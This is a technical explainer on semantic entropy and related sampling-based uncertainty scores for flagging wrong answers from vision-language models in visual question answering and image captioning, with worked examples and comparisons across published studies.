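# Semantic entropy and sampling agreement for visual question answering and image captioning

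## What semantic entropy measures and what an image changes

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers to one question differ in meaning. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. The entropy is zero when all the answers fall into one group, and it grows as they spread over more groups. A high value is a warning that the answer may be wrong. Researchers at Oxford devised the measure for models that handle only text. More recent work applies it to vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text as input and produce text. It can flag a doubtful answer about a photograph without a reference answer, but images add sources of error that the text-only work did not have to address.

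### From image to sampled answer

Most current VLMs have a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two (Vo, *From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). The encoder typically cuts the image into small square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connecting part converts these lists into a form the language model can process alongside words. In Qwen3-VL, for example, a family of VLMs from Alibaba's Qwen team, a small neural network compresses each two-by-two block of image features into a single "visual token" (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The language model then uses the visual tokens as context, much as it uses the words of the question.

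The answer comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and whatever it has already written. The decoding program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *s* is therefore a product of the probabilities at each step:

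$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here *x* stands for the image and the prompt together, and $s_{<i}$ for the tokens before the *i*-th.

Semantic entropy depends on answers varying from run to run for the same image and question. They can vary if the program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, but they should not if it always takes the most likely token. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into each draw. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures raise the probability of the most likely token. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "wolf" 0.4. At temperature 0.1 the probability of "dog" rises to about 0.98, so the model looks almost certain even though its own probabilities were close.

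Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a text question about an image, such as Vo's example, "How many people are on the boat?" Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form, open-ended version of the task in *VQA* and released about 250,000 images with 760,000 questions. Many of the answers are only a few words long, which makes them easy to grade automatically. Image captioning is the task of describing an image without a particular question to answer. Two good captions of the same image may mention quite different things.

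Hallucination here means content in an answer or caption that the image does not support. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how early research concentrated on objects that a caption mentions but the image lacks, and how later work added attributes and relations. In *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) sort the errors by level. Calling apples peaches is an object-level error, getting the shape or colour of a clock wrong is an attribute-level error, and saying something is on the right when it is on the left is a scene-level error. They also count answers that contradict established knowledge about the world, such as identifying the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids. These errors can overlap with content the image does not support, since a photograph of the Louvre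 does not support "Egyptian pyramids" either.

Experiments on hallucination detection usually count a broader set of errors than hallucinations. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on twelve VLMs and counted any response that disagreed with the reference answer as an error. This is nearly equivalent to hallucination for short answers, but they point out that for long answers it also includes omissions and over-cautious non-answers. A detector's score on such a test therefore measures how well it finds errors, some of which involve no invented content.

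### From word strings to meanings

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) explained why it is misleading to measure a language model's uncertainty by the entropy of its distribution over strings of words. A model may divide its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". The entropy over strings is then high, even though the model is not uncertain about anything a reader would care about. Image classifiers don't have this problem because their classes exclude one another, whereas sentences often overlap in meaning.

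Their remedy was to compute the entropy over meanings. The procedure samples several answers, puts answers that follow from one another into one semantic cluster, and adds up the probabilities within each cluster. Writing *c* for a cluster, the semantic entropy of an input *x* is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, each answer has a different meaning and forms its own cluster. The entropy is then 0.94 (with natural logarithms) over both strings and meanings. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" with the same probability, the entropy over strings is still 0.94. But there are now only two clusters of meaning, Paris with 0.9 and London with 0.1, so the entropy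 over meanings drops to 0.33. String entropy therefore doesn't distinguish uncertainty between Paris and Rome from uncertainty between two ways of saying Paris, which is the distinction that matters for spotting errors.

In practice nobody can list every answer a model might give, so the sum runs over the clusters that turn up in the sample. The two founding papers use different formulas for this. The formula in the 2023 paper averages the negative log-probabilities of the sampled clusters with equal weight. The follow-up, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), rescales the cluster probabilities to sum to 1 and weights each logarithm by its cluster's probability, as the definition above does. On the second Paris example, the equal-weight formula gives about 1.20 instead of 0.33 because the unlikely London cluster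 counts as much as the dominant one.

Farquhar and colleagues also introduced discrete semantic entropy, which ignores the model's probabilities and instead uses each cluster's share of the sampled answers as its probability. If nine of ten answers mean Paris and one means London, the entropy is again 0.33. They needed this variant because GPT-4 did not expose its output probabilities at the time, and they report that it performs about as well as the standard one. The variant also makes the method usable on a commercial VLM that returns only text.

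### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

The 2024 paper in *Nature* was more exact than its predecessor about what the method can find. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named KRAS G12D, even though the instructions were identical.

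The method depends on the assumption that a model will give different answers on different runs when it does not have the answer. The model must also give roughly consistent answers when it does have the answer. If its answers varied just as much on questions it gets right, high entropy would not help a user identify wrong answers.

The assumption is usually tested with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Farquhar and colleagues tested six text-only models on five question sets covering trivia, reading comprehension, life sciences, search queries and school arithmetic, sampling ten answers per question. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy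 reached 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states to predict wrong answers. The assumption therefore holds often enough to be useful, and clustering by meaning accounts for a good part of the gain. However, in about one in five pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer got the higher uncertainty score.

Some of those misses are bad luck in the sampling, but others are errors that the method cannot detect. A model that has absorbed a common misconception from its training data will repeat it on every run. All the samples then land in one cluster, the entropy is zero, and the score is the same as for a fact the model has right. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address answers that are consistently wrong because of erroneous training data or systematic failures of reasoning, which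 they regard as separate mechanisms that need separate treatment. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives one small example in which a language model's sampled answers to a mathematics question all agree on a wrong result, while the model's internal state still carries signs of uncertainty.

Farquhar and colleagues infer that errors that vary between samples, rather than repeating in this way, are a principal category. They reason that the trained classifier could in principle learn to recognise any sort of error, yet semantic entropy still outperformed it. That is fair evidence for the models they tested, which date from 2023, but the set-up favoured the conclusion. They withheld the background passages that accompany some of the questions so that the models would have to guess, because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages.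 In VQA, the model is always given the image, which provides evidence as the passages would, and errors made with that evidence available may not vary as much as errors made without it.

Semantic entropy also seems to miss a larger share of errors as models grow. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), a study of text-only models, reports that errors that change between samples become much rarer in larger models, while errors that repeat stay as frequent or become more frequent. If the same holds for VLMs, larger models make fewer mistakes in total, but a larger fraction of those mistakes leave semantic entropy at zero.

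### What an image changes

The formula is the same for a VLM, except that *x* now includes an image. On the twelve VLMs and five VQA benchmarks that Seifi and colleagues used, semantic entropy with ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.71. That is lower than the 0.790 for text, but the models, questions and answer lengths also differ, so we can't attribute the gap to images alone. There are still specific reasons to expect images to cause problems for semantic entropy.

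Sampling can miss uncertainty about what an image shows, because random draws happen only at the last stage, when the language model chooses tokens. If the visual encoder has already encoded only one reading of an ambiguous image, the sampled answers may not vary. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photograph of a bag that a model calls a "pouch" in every sample, so semantic entropy is low even though the answer is wrong. To check whether this happens systematically, they took ambiguous images on which the VLM Qwen2.5-VL had answered incorrectly and divided them by how definite the model's internal representation of the image was. They measured definiteness by translating each visual token into a probability distribution over words and averaging the entropies of those distributions. A good detector should have given all these images high scores,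 since every answer was wrong, but semantic entropy was high only where the visual representation was itself indefinite. The translation into words is an indirect measure of what the encoder represents, and the published comparison covers one model on one dataset, but the result fits the mechanism well.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, when the image is clear but has little influence on the answer. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, give the example of a blue orange. Asked what colour it is, a VLM may confidently answer "orange", following what it has learned from text. They also ran several VLMs with and without the image and compared the internal states. Correct and confident answers depended more on the image than incorrect and uncertain ones did. This is a correlation over many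 answers, and a confident reply of "orange" would be an exception to it.

An image also makes it harder to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues noted that this judgement depends on context even in text. "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" only to someone who has read the question. With an image, the context may be visual. "The man on the left" and "the man in the red coat" are the same answer only if the man on the left is wearing the red coat, which a judge that compares only the texts cannot check.

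Captions add a difficulty because each one makes many claims. Two captions can describe the same dog but give its collar different colours, and only one may mention the fence. Farquhar and colleagues met the same problem in written biographies, where one sample would describe a person's family and the next their profession. Comparing whole passages made this change of topic look like a factual disagreement.

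Finally, VLMs learn from their training images which objects tend to appear together. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) describes how this leads models to report an object without visual evidence because an object that usually appears with it is in the picture. This learned association does not depend on the random seed, so the same absent object can turn up in every sample.

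## Sampling answers to one visual question and computing a score

The basic procedure leaves the image and the question unchanged and relies only on the randomness of decoding. It has four steps:

1. Run the VLM once at a low temperature, typically 0.1, and keep the answer. This is the answer a user would see, and the one to be judged right or wrong.
2. Run the VLM N more times on the same image and question at a higher temperature, typically 1.
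3. Group the N samples into semantic clusters.
4. Compute a score from the clusters, usually the semantic entropy.

Seifi and colleagues followed this procedure on their twelve VLMs, with N set to 5 or 10. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) used ten samples and the same two temperatures for questions without images in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*.

Semantic entropy, the score in step 4, measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. It does not use the low-temperature answer from step 1, so it is the same whether that answer belongs to the largest cluster or to none. The answer usually belongs to the largest cluster, but it may not when the model can phrase the most likely meaning in many ways and a less likely meaning in only one. That single phrasing may then be more likely than any one phrasing of the most likely meaning, and low-temperature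 decoding tends to pick it.

### Temperature and number of samples

A low temperature suits the delivered answer because it keeps the model close to its most likely wording, but it is a poor choice for the samples because nearly all of them would have the same text. Seifi and colleagues measured the effect of temperature on a related score, the highest entropy of the model's next-token probabilities along the answer. On short answers, the score's AUROC was 0.62 at temperature 0.1 and 0.75 at temperature 1.

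Temperatures above 1 instead add disagreement that the setting causes. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "dog" and 0.4 to "wolf" at temperature 1 samples them with probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45 at temperature 2. At temperature 1, the share of samples in a cluster estimates the model's own probability for that meaning.

That is strictly true only if the decoding program keeps unlikely tokens, and many programs discard them. Seifi and colleagues drew each token from the 50 most likely, narrowed further to the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. If a model gives "mug" 0.60, "cup" 0.35 and "bowl" 0.05, the first two together exceed 90%, so "bowl" never appears. Two experiments at "temperature 1" may therefore not be comparable if their cut-offs differ.

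The choice of N depends mostly on how much compute it requires. Ten samples plus the delivered answer require eleven runs of the VLM per question. Using a judge to check every pair of sampled answers in both directions requires up to 90 calls to a second model, although a program can merge identical answers without those calls. In the twelve-model comparison, ten samples gave an average AUROC of 0.71 and five gave 0.68. On a smaller test with Qwen models, doubling N from 10 to 20 raised AUROC only from 0.67 to 0.68. The share of questions those models could answer while keeping errors at or below 20% rose more, from 0.21 to 0.27, so extra samples may be worth the compute if the user cares about that figure.

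A small N also makes the score coarse. Entropy computed from counts can take only seven different values with five samples, and at most 42 with ten. Many questions therefore get the same score, which can't be used to rank them by how reliable their answers are.

### Entropy and majority share for ten answers

Suppose a VLM gives ten answers to "What is on the table?": six times "mug", three times "cup" and once "bowl". If the judge keeps these as three clusters, the discrete semantic entropy is

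$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 \approx 0.898$$

The score is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Ten samples can score at most ln 10 = 2.303, when all ten differ in meaning, so 0.898 is moderate disagreement. With five samples the maximum is 1.609, so a threshold chosen for one N does not carry over to another. The score also depends heavily on the judge. Merging "mug" and "cup" would lower it to 0.325.

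Majority share is a simpler score, the fraction of samples in the largest cluster, here 0.6. A low share means high uncertainty. With only two clusters, majority share and entropy always rank questions the same way, but with three or more they can disagree:

| Cluster sizes among ten samples | Entropy (nats) | Majority share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5, 5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.898 | 0.6 |
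| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.228 | 0.6 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.748 | 0.4 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.748 | 0.2 |

The mug question is more uncertain than an even split between two answers when measured by entropy, but less uncertain when measured by majority share. The last two rows have exactly the same entropy, although only one has a clear favourite.

If the model's sampling frequencies matched its chances of being right, and the user received the most frequent answer, the chance of an error would be exactly one minus the majority share, however the other samples were spread. This is an argument for using majority share as the score. But real models' frequencies don't match that closely, and a wide scatter among the minority answers may be a sign that the model is guessing, which majority share doesn't capture. The choice of score therefore has to be settled by testing on questions with known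 answers.

### Counts or token probabilities

If the program can read the model's token probabilities, it can weight each cluster by them instead of by its number of samples:

$$\hat p(c) = \frac{\sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)}$$

Both sums include only the sampled answers. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers tend to have very small values. Seifi and colleagues therefore used length-normalised values, which are the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. These values are relative weights rather than true probabilities of whole answers.

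Short visual answers cause a practical problem because they repeat word for word. Suppose the model gives "mug" a probability of 0.55, "cup" 0.30 and "bowl" 0.05. If the program adds each distinct string's probability once, the entropy is 0.83. If it adds the probability every time the string is drawn, "mug" counts six times and the entropy falls to 0.58. The second method counts an answer's frequency twice, through the number of draws and through the probability.

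Counts are the only option when token probabilities are unavailable. They also make sense for long answers, where a meaning can be phrased in very many ways and the token-probability formula adds up only the few phrasings that were sampled. Token probabilities should help most with short answers and few samples, since they can give different scores to two questions with identical counts. Farquhar and colleagues found the two versions about equally good on text, so the difference may be small in practice.

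### Scores that allow for partial agreement

Clustering treats any two answers as either the same or completely different. If the judge puts "mug" and "cup" in separate clusters, they count as just as different as "mug" and "giraffe". Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, proposed a score that accounts for how closely the answers are related.

Kernel language entropy starts with the same samples and the same entailment judge. The judge's verdicts fill a table *W* of link strengths between answers. In the version that Seifi and colleagues used, the strength is 2 if each answer follows from the other, 1 if only one direction holds, and 0 if neither does. Let *D* be the diagonal matrix that holds each answer's total link strength. The program then computes

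$$L = D - W, \qquad K = e^{-tL}$$

The matrix *K* is called a heat kernel. If one imagines placing some heat on one answer and letting it flow along the links for a time *t*, *K* records how much reaches each of the others. The program rescales *K* so that every diagonal entry is 1/N. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are then non-negative and sum to 1, like probabilities, and the score is their entropy:

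$$KLE(x) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

With *t* = 0.3, as in the twelve-model comparison, ten identical answers score 0.15 and ten unrelated ones score 2.30. The mug example scores 1.45 if the judge finds no link between its three groups, and 0.94 if the judge classifies a mug as a cup but not a cup as a mug. Semantic entropy is 0.898 in both cases because bidirectional entailment does not count a link that holds in only one direction.

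The gain is larger when samples scatter. Suppose ten answers each add a detail to the one before, starting with "a mug", "a blue mug" and "a chipped blue mug". Every longer answer entails every shorter one, but not the reverse, so each answer forms its own cluster and semantic entropy reaches its maximum of 2.30. Kernel language entropy is 1.30. For ten unrelated guesses, both scores are 2.30, so only kernel language entropy distinguishes the two cases.

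Nikitin and colleagues report that their score detects errors better than semantic entropy across text-only models and datasets. On VLMs, Seifi and colleagues found that it had an average AUROC of 0.74, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. The difference was greatest on MM-Vet (0.81 against 0.71), a benchmark with short free-form answers, where the samples typically spread over several clusters. They computed both scores from the same samples and judgements, so the improvement comes from the formula alone and requires almost no extra computation.

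Semantic nearest neighbour entropy, from *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025), drops the clusters and works directly with a similarity $S_{ij}$ between each pair of answers:

$$SNNE(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(\frac{S_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

The inner sum is large for an answer with close neighbours, so a more negative score means more agreement. The similarity can be the cosine between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each answer's meaning. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) uses cosine similarity in this way and applies the score to conversation. A smaller value of the parameter $\tau$ gives the nearest neighbours more weight. With $\tau$ = 1 and a similarity of 0 between different words, the mug example scores −2.87. Raising the similarity of "mug" and "cup" to 0.8 lowers the score to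 −3.09.

Discrete semantic entropy is the special case in which every answer in the same cluster contributes 1 to the inner sum and every other answer contributes 0. The inner sum then counts the members of the cluster, and the mug example gives −(6 ln 6 + 3 ln 3 + ln 1)/10 = −1.405. Adding the constant ln 10 gives 0.898 again.

Differences in wording can inflate both graded scores. Ta and colleagues point out that any score that averages distances between pairs of answers will be above zero if the wordings differ even slightly, even when all the answers mean the same thing. They split the average into distances within clusters, which mostly reflect wording, and distances between clusters, which reflect meaning, and recommend measuring only the second. The inflation distorts comparisons between questions because wording varies more for some questions than for others. A question usually answered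 in full sentences can look more uncertain than one answered in a single word.

How serious this problem is depends on the comparison method. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common methods on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. An entailment model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence saying the same. A general sentence encoder made the reverse error, giving 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. They then trained an encoder to recognise whether two answers to a question state the same fact, and used it in existing scores, including semantic entropy and kernel language entropy. This improved results in 120 of 126 test settings across language models and VLMs. On this evidence, the comparison is a larger problem than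 the formula, and a better formula can't make up for a poor comparison.

### When a low score is misleading

Short answers tend to fall into one cluster. If a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.9, ten independent samples all agree about 35% of the time. At 0.99, they all agree about 90% of the time. Whenever all ten agree, the entropy is exactly zero, so the score is the same for both models. Weighting by token probabilities does not help, because the only cluster in the sample gets a share of 1 whatever its probability was.

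Entropy computed from the next-token probabilities keeps this information. Seifi and colleagues found that on short answers it did slightly better than semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.73, and needed two runs of the VLM instead of eleven. Multiple-choice questions are the worst case, where ten samples fall into only one or two clusters on average. When Seifi and colleagues removed the options from two multiple-choice benchmarks and let the models answer freely, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.74 to 0.80. The questions also became much harder, so the change in format may not explain all of the rise.

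A small sample also underestimates entropy when there are many possible answers, because it misses some of them. If a model's answers have ten equally likely meanings, the true entropy is ln 10, but ten samples include only about 6.5 of the meanings on average. The computed entropy reaches ln 10 only if all ten samples differ in meaning, which happens about once in 2,800 tries. McCabe and colleagues confirmed the bias for five models on text-only questions by comparing estimates from small samples with a reference value computed from 100 samples and their token probabilities.

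Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen from how many they have seen only once. If $f_1$ clusters contain a single sample, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{N}$$

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) defines coverage as the total probability of the classes that appear in the sample. In the mug example only "bowl" appears once, so the estimate is 0.9, leaving 10% for meanings that never turned up. An existing estimator, known as Chao–Shen, shrinks each observed share $\hat p_i$ by this factor and then compensates for clusters that a sample of this size would probably miss:

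$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \log(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C \hat p_i)^N}$$

The denominator is the estimated chance that a cluster of that probability appears at least once in N samples. Dividing by it increases the contribution of rare clusters to compensate for those that were not sampled. In the mug example, the entropy rises from 0.898 to 1.06.

The Good–Turing estimate fails in two cases. If every sample has a different meaning, estimated coverage is zero and the formula is undefined. If no cluster has just one sample, estimated coverage is complete, so ten identical answers still score zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore estimate the number of meanings in two ways. The first uses Good–Turing to turn *k* observed clusters into $kN/(N-f_1)$, which is 3.33 for the mug example. The second uses the strength of the entailment links to estimate how many separate groups the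 answers form. They choose the larger estimate, or the link-based one if all samples differ, and replace $\hat C$ in the formula above with *k* divided by the chosen estimate.

Converting coverage to a number of meanings treats the share of probability seen as the share of meanings seen, but these are equal only if all meanings are equally likely. Unseen meanings are usually rare, so a missing 10% of probability could contain many of them, and 3.33 is probably too low.

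The correction still brought the ten-sample entropy closer to the reference in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it cut the mean squared error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. It also flagged wrong answers better than the uncorrected count-based score. The estimated number of meanings, used alone as a score, was among the best of the methods that need only the model's text. A follow-up, *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), reports gains mainly at the smallest sample sizes, as one would expect. For VLMs, the correction looks most promising for open questions with many plausible answers, and it helps little when the samples already agree.

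### Agreement across rephrased questions

An early method for VQA varied the wording of the question instead of relying on random decoding. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, wanted to identify unreliable answers from a VLM that returns only text. They reasoned that a model that understands a question should give the same answer when the question is reworded.

Khan and Fu's algorithm asks the VLM the original question, then gives the image and the VLM's answer to a second, smaller model, which they had trained to produce questions from an image and an answer. The VLM answers each generated question, and the score is the fraction of these answers identical to the original one. Khan and Fu used up to five generated questions. The algorithm doesn't cluster answers by meaning, so "cup" counts as a disagreement with "mug". The score measures agreement with the original answer,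 unlike majority share, which measures agreement with the most common answer.

Khan and Fu acknowledge that many of the generated questions are not valid rephrasings, and they were surprised that the method works anyway. For a surfing photograph and the answer "water", the generator produced "where is the surfboard?" and "what is the water called?". A VLM could reasonably answer the second with the name of an ocean and lose a point for it.

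The test let the VLM decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers after rejecting the ones it is most uncertain about. On OK-VQA, a benchmark that requires outside knowledge, a VLM called BLIP could answer 25% of all questions at a 20% error rate when it rejected questions by its own confidence. Among questions where all five generated questions led to the same answer, it could answer 44% at that error rate. This shows that the model does better on questions with full agreement, even after taking its confidence into account. But only about 40% of the OK-VQA questions reached full agreement, so filtering by it let the model answer roughly 18% of the whole set, compared with 25% using confidence alone.

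Agreement helped less on AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to make VQA models fail. At a 40% error rate, BLIP's coverage was 51% over all questions and 53% among those with full agreement. At a 20% error rate, coverage was about 1% for both. The models were small by current standards, from about 200 million to 11 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for newer VLMs.

Later results give little reason to prefer rephrasing to plain sampling. Seifi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.67 with semantic entropy alone and 0.66 when they added rephrased questions. Their rephrasings came from a language model rather than a question generator, so this is not a direct test of Khan and Fu's algorithm. Ta and colleagues offer an explanation for the lack of improvement. When both the question and the image vary, the wording of the question affects the answers more than the changes to the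 image do. Disagreement across rephrasings may then mean that the model is sensitive to the prompt, even if the image is clear.

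## Deciding whether two answers mean the same

In the mug example, the score depends on the entailment judge, the model that decides whether one answer follows from another. If the judge puts "mug" and "cup" in the same cluster, one cluster has nine answers and the other has one, and the entropy falls from 0.898 to −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325. Most experiments on VLMs use a judge that reads only text, although some pairs of answers mean the same thing for one picture but not for another.

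### Bidirectional entailment

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "There are two dogs on the grass" entails "There are dogs on the grass", but the reverse doesn't hold. Bidirectional entailment puts two answers in one cluster only if each entails the other. Farquhar and colleagues build the clusters in this way:

1. The first sampled answer starts a cluster.
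2. The program compares the next answer with the first member of an existing cluster, asking the judge about both directions.
3. If both directions hold, the answer joins that cluster. If not, the program tries the next cluster.
4. An answer that matches no cluster starts a new one, and the program moves on to the next sample.

Comparing each answer with only one member of each existing cluster takes 18 calls to the judge if all ten answers match and up to 90 if all ten differ. This is safe if sameness of meaning is transitive, so that an answer matching one member of a cluster would match all the others.

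The judge needs the question because a one-word answer asserts nothing by itself. "Two" entails "There are two dogs on the grass" only when it answers a question such as "How many dogs are on the grass?" Farquhar and colleagues therefore put the question before each answer when they use a small entailment model. When they use a general language model, they give it the question and both answers and ask whether the first answer semantically entails the second. The allowed replies are "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral".

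Entailment can be too strict even when the judge is given the question. Farquhar and colleagues report that a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the judge put the answers in two clusters and the entropy wrongly indicated an error. The same problem can arise in visual question answering. Asked only what kind of vehicle is in a picture, a model may answer "a bus" in one sample and "a red bus" in another.

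### Small models, language models and embeddings

Researchers have traditionally compared the meanings of answers with DeBERTa, a small language model further trained on sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and it is still common. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), a paper on when VLMs should decline to answer, uses it to cluster ten answers per question for its semantic entropy baseline. Ta and colleagues use it to measure distances between answers about images, and acknowledge that their results may depend on the quality of that measure.

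General language models are larger and slower, but they follow instructions about what should count as a match. Farquhar and colleagues tried both kinds of judge and chose GPT-3.5 because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters and led to good error detection. *CUSP* (2026) uses a language model to sort the answers of several VLMs into a shared set of clusters, so that each model's entropy is calculated over the same meanings. The VLM that gave the answers can also judge them, which avoids running a second model. If it compares only the text of the answers, it works in the same way as any other language-model judge.

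Text comparison can also be used with models that produce pictures, video or sound. *Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a captioning model to describe each output and a language model to compare the descriptions in pairs. This comparison misses anything the captions leave out. Two generated pictures captioned "a dog on a lawn" will share a cluster even if one dog is a poodle and the other a greyhound.

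Comparing embeddings takes the least computation. Two answers match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. Ten answers need ten runs of a sentence encoder and some simple arithmetic. However, cosine similarity is symmetric and has no separate value for contradiction, so "the light is on" and "the light is off" may score as similar because they share most of their words.

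Hoche and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates should rely on factual equivalence, meaning that two answers state the same fact in reply to the question, and that none of these judges measures it. Entailment is stricter because extra detail lowers the score, while embedding similarity is looser because a shared topic raises it. In their tests on text, entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.27 when a model's correct sentence was paired with the reference answer alone, such as "The capital of France is Paris" with "Paris". VLMs often mix full sentences and bare answers when the prompt doesn't fix the length of the answer.

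Their own encoder reads the question together with one answer. To train it, they sampled many answers to factual questions from a language model and had a second model mark each as correct or incorrect. Two correct answers to the same question form a matching pair, while a correct and an incorrect answer form a mismatched pair. Training pushes the similarity of the matching pair at least 0.2 above that of the mismatched pair. With this encoder, the best version of the scores they tested reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest method without it.

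The training rule treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent. That is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "What is on the table?", where "a mug" and "a newspaper" may both be correct. The encoder also never receives the image, so it can learn to ignore length and phrasing but can't determine which man in a picture is wearing red.

### Entailment against embeddings on medical images

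*HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) is a large comparison of entailment and embedding clusters for VLMs on medical images. Three VLMs answered 451 questions about radiology images and 500 about endoscopy images, under four prompts that set the answer style, from a minimal label to a full sentence. DeBERTa judged entailment, and a general sentence encoder produced the embeddings. Each method was run on the answers alone and again with the question added to each answer. A language model judged the delivered answers right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers.

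For the VLM Qwen2.5-VL, semantic entropy reached these AUROC values:

| Images and answer style | Entailment, with question | Entailment, answer only | Embeddings, with question | Embeddings, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology, minimal label | 0.772 | 0.764 | 0.651 | 0.778 |
| Radiology, short phrase | 0.776 | 0.738 | 0.685 | 0.724 |
| Radiology, one sentence | 0.706 | 0.707 | 0.631 | 0.663 |
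| Endoscopy, minimal label | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.781 | 0.768 |
| Endoscopy, short phrase | 0.848 | 0.814 | 0.847 | 0.823 |
| Endoscopy, one sentence | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.794 | 0.806 |

Gautam and colleagues conclude that embeddings often do better than DeBERTa on bare answers, but their full results support this only for some models and very short answers. Across all three VLMs and three uncertainty scores, embeddings did better in 18 of the 72 comparisons on bare answers and in 16 of 72 with the question added. They did better in none of the 36 comparisons in which the VLM answered in a full sentence. The embedding method also had an advantage, because Gautam and colleagues chose its similarity threshold to maximise AUROC on labelled examples and did not tune DeBERTa this way. Many of the differences are small, and the researchers treat gaps of 0.01 to 0.02 as possible noise.

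Giving the entailment judge the question helped less than the argument about one-word answers would suggest. On minimal labels, it changed the AUROC of semantic entropy by between −0.033 and +0.008. On short phrases, it raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 for two of the three VLMs. This is probably because minimal labels all have the same form. "Polyp" matches "polyp" and differs from "ulcer" regardless of the question, so the question should matter most when some samples are single words and others are longer. With embeddings, adding the question can worsen results, as in the first row of the table. Gautam and colleagues explain that a long shared question makes all the texts look alike.

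### Chains of matches

Real judges' verdicts are not always transitive. Suppose a VLM answers "What colour is the car?" with "blue" four times, "blue-green" twice and "green" four times. A judge may match "blue" with "blue-green" and "blue-green" with "green", but not "blue" with "green". The score then depends on the rule for merging answers into groups.

Many programs treat every match as a link and put all connected answers in one cluster. Here "blue-green" links "blue" to "green", so the entropy is zero even though the VLM's answers disagree about the colour. If the two "blue-green" samples had been one more "blue" and one more "green", the entropy would have been 0.693.

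Comparing each new answer with only the first member of each cluster avoids some of these mergers but makes the score depend on the order of the samples. If "blue" or "green" comes first, the clusters have six and four members and the entropy is 0.673. If "blue-green" comes first, as it would in one in five random orderings, every later answer matches it and the entropy is zero. A stricter rule admits an answer only if it matches every member of the cluster. This prevents chains, but a single mistaken "no" from the judge can then split a cluster.

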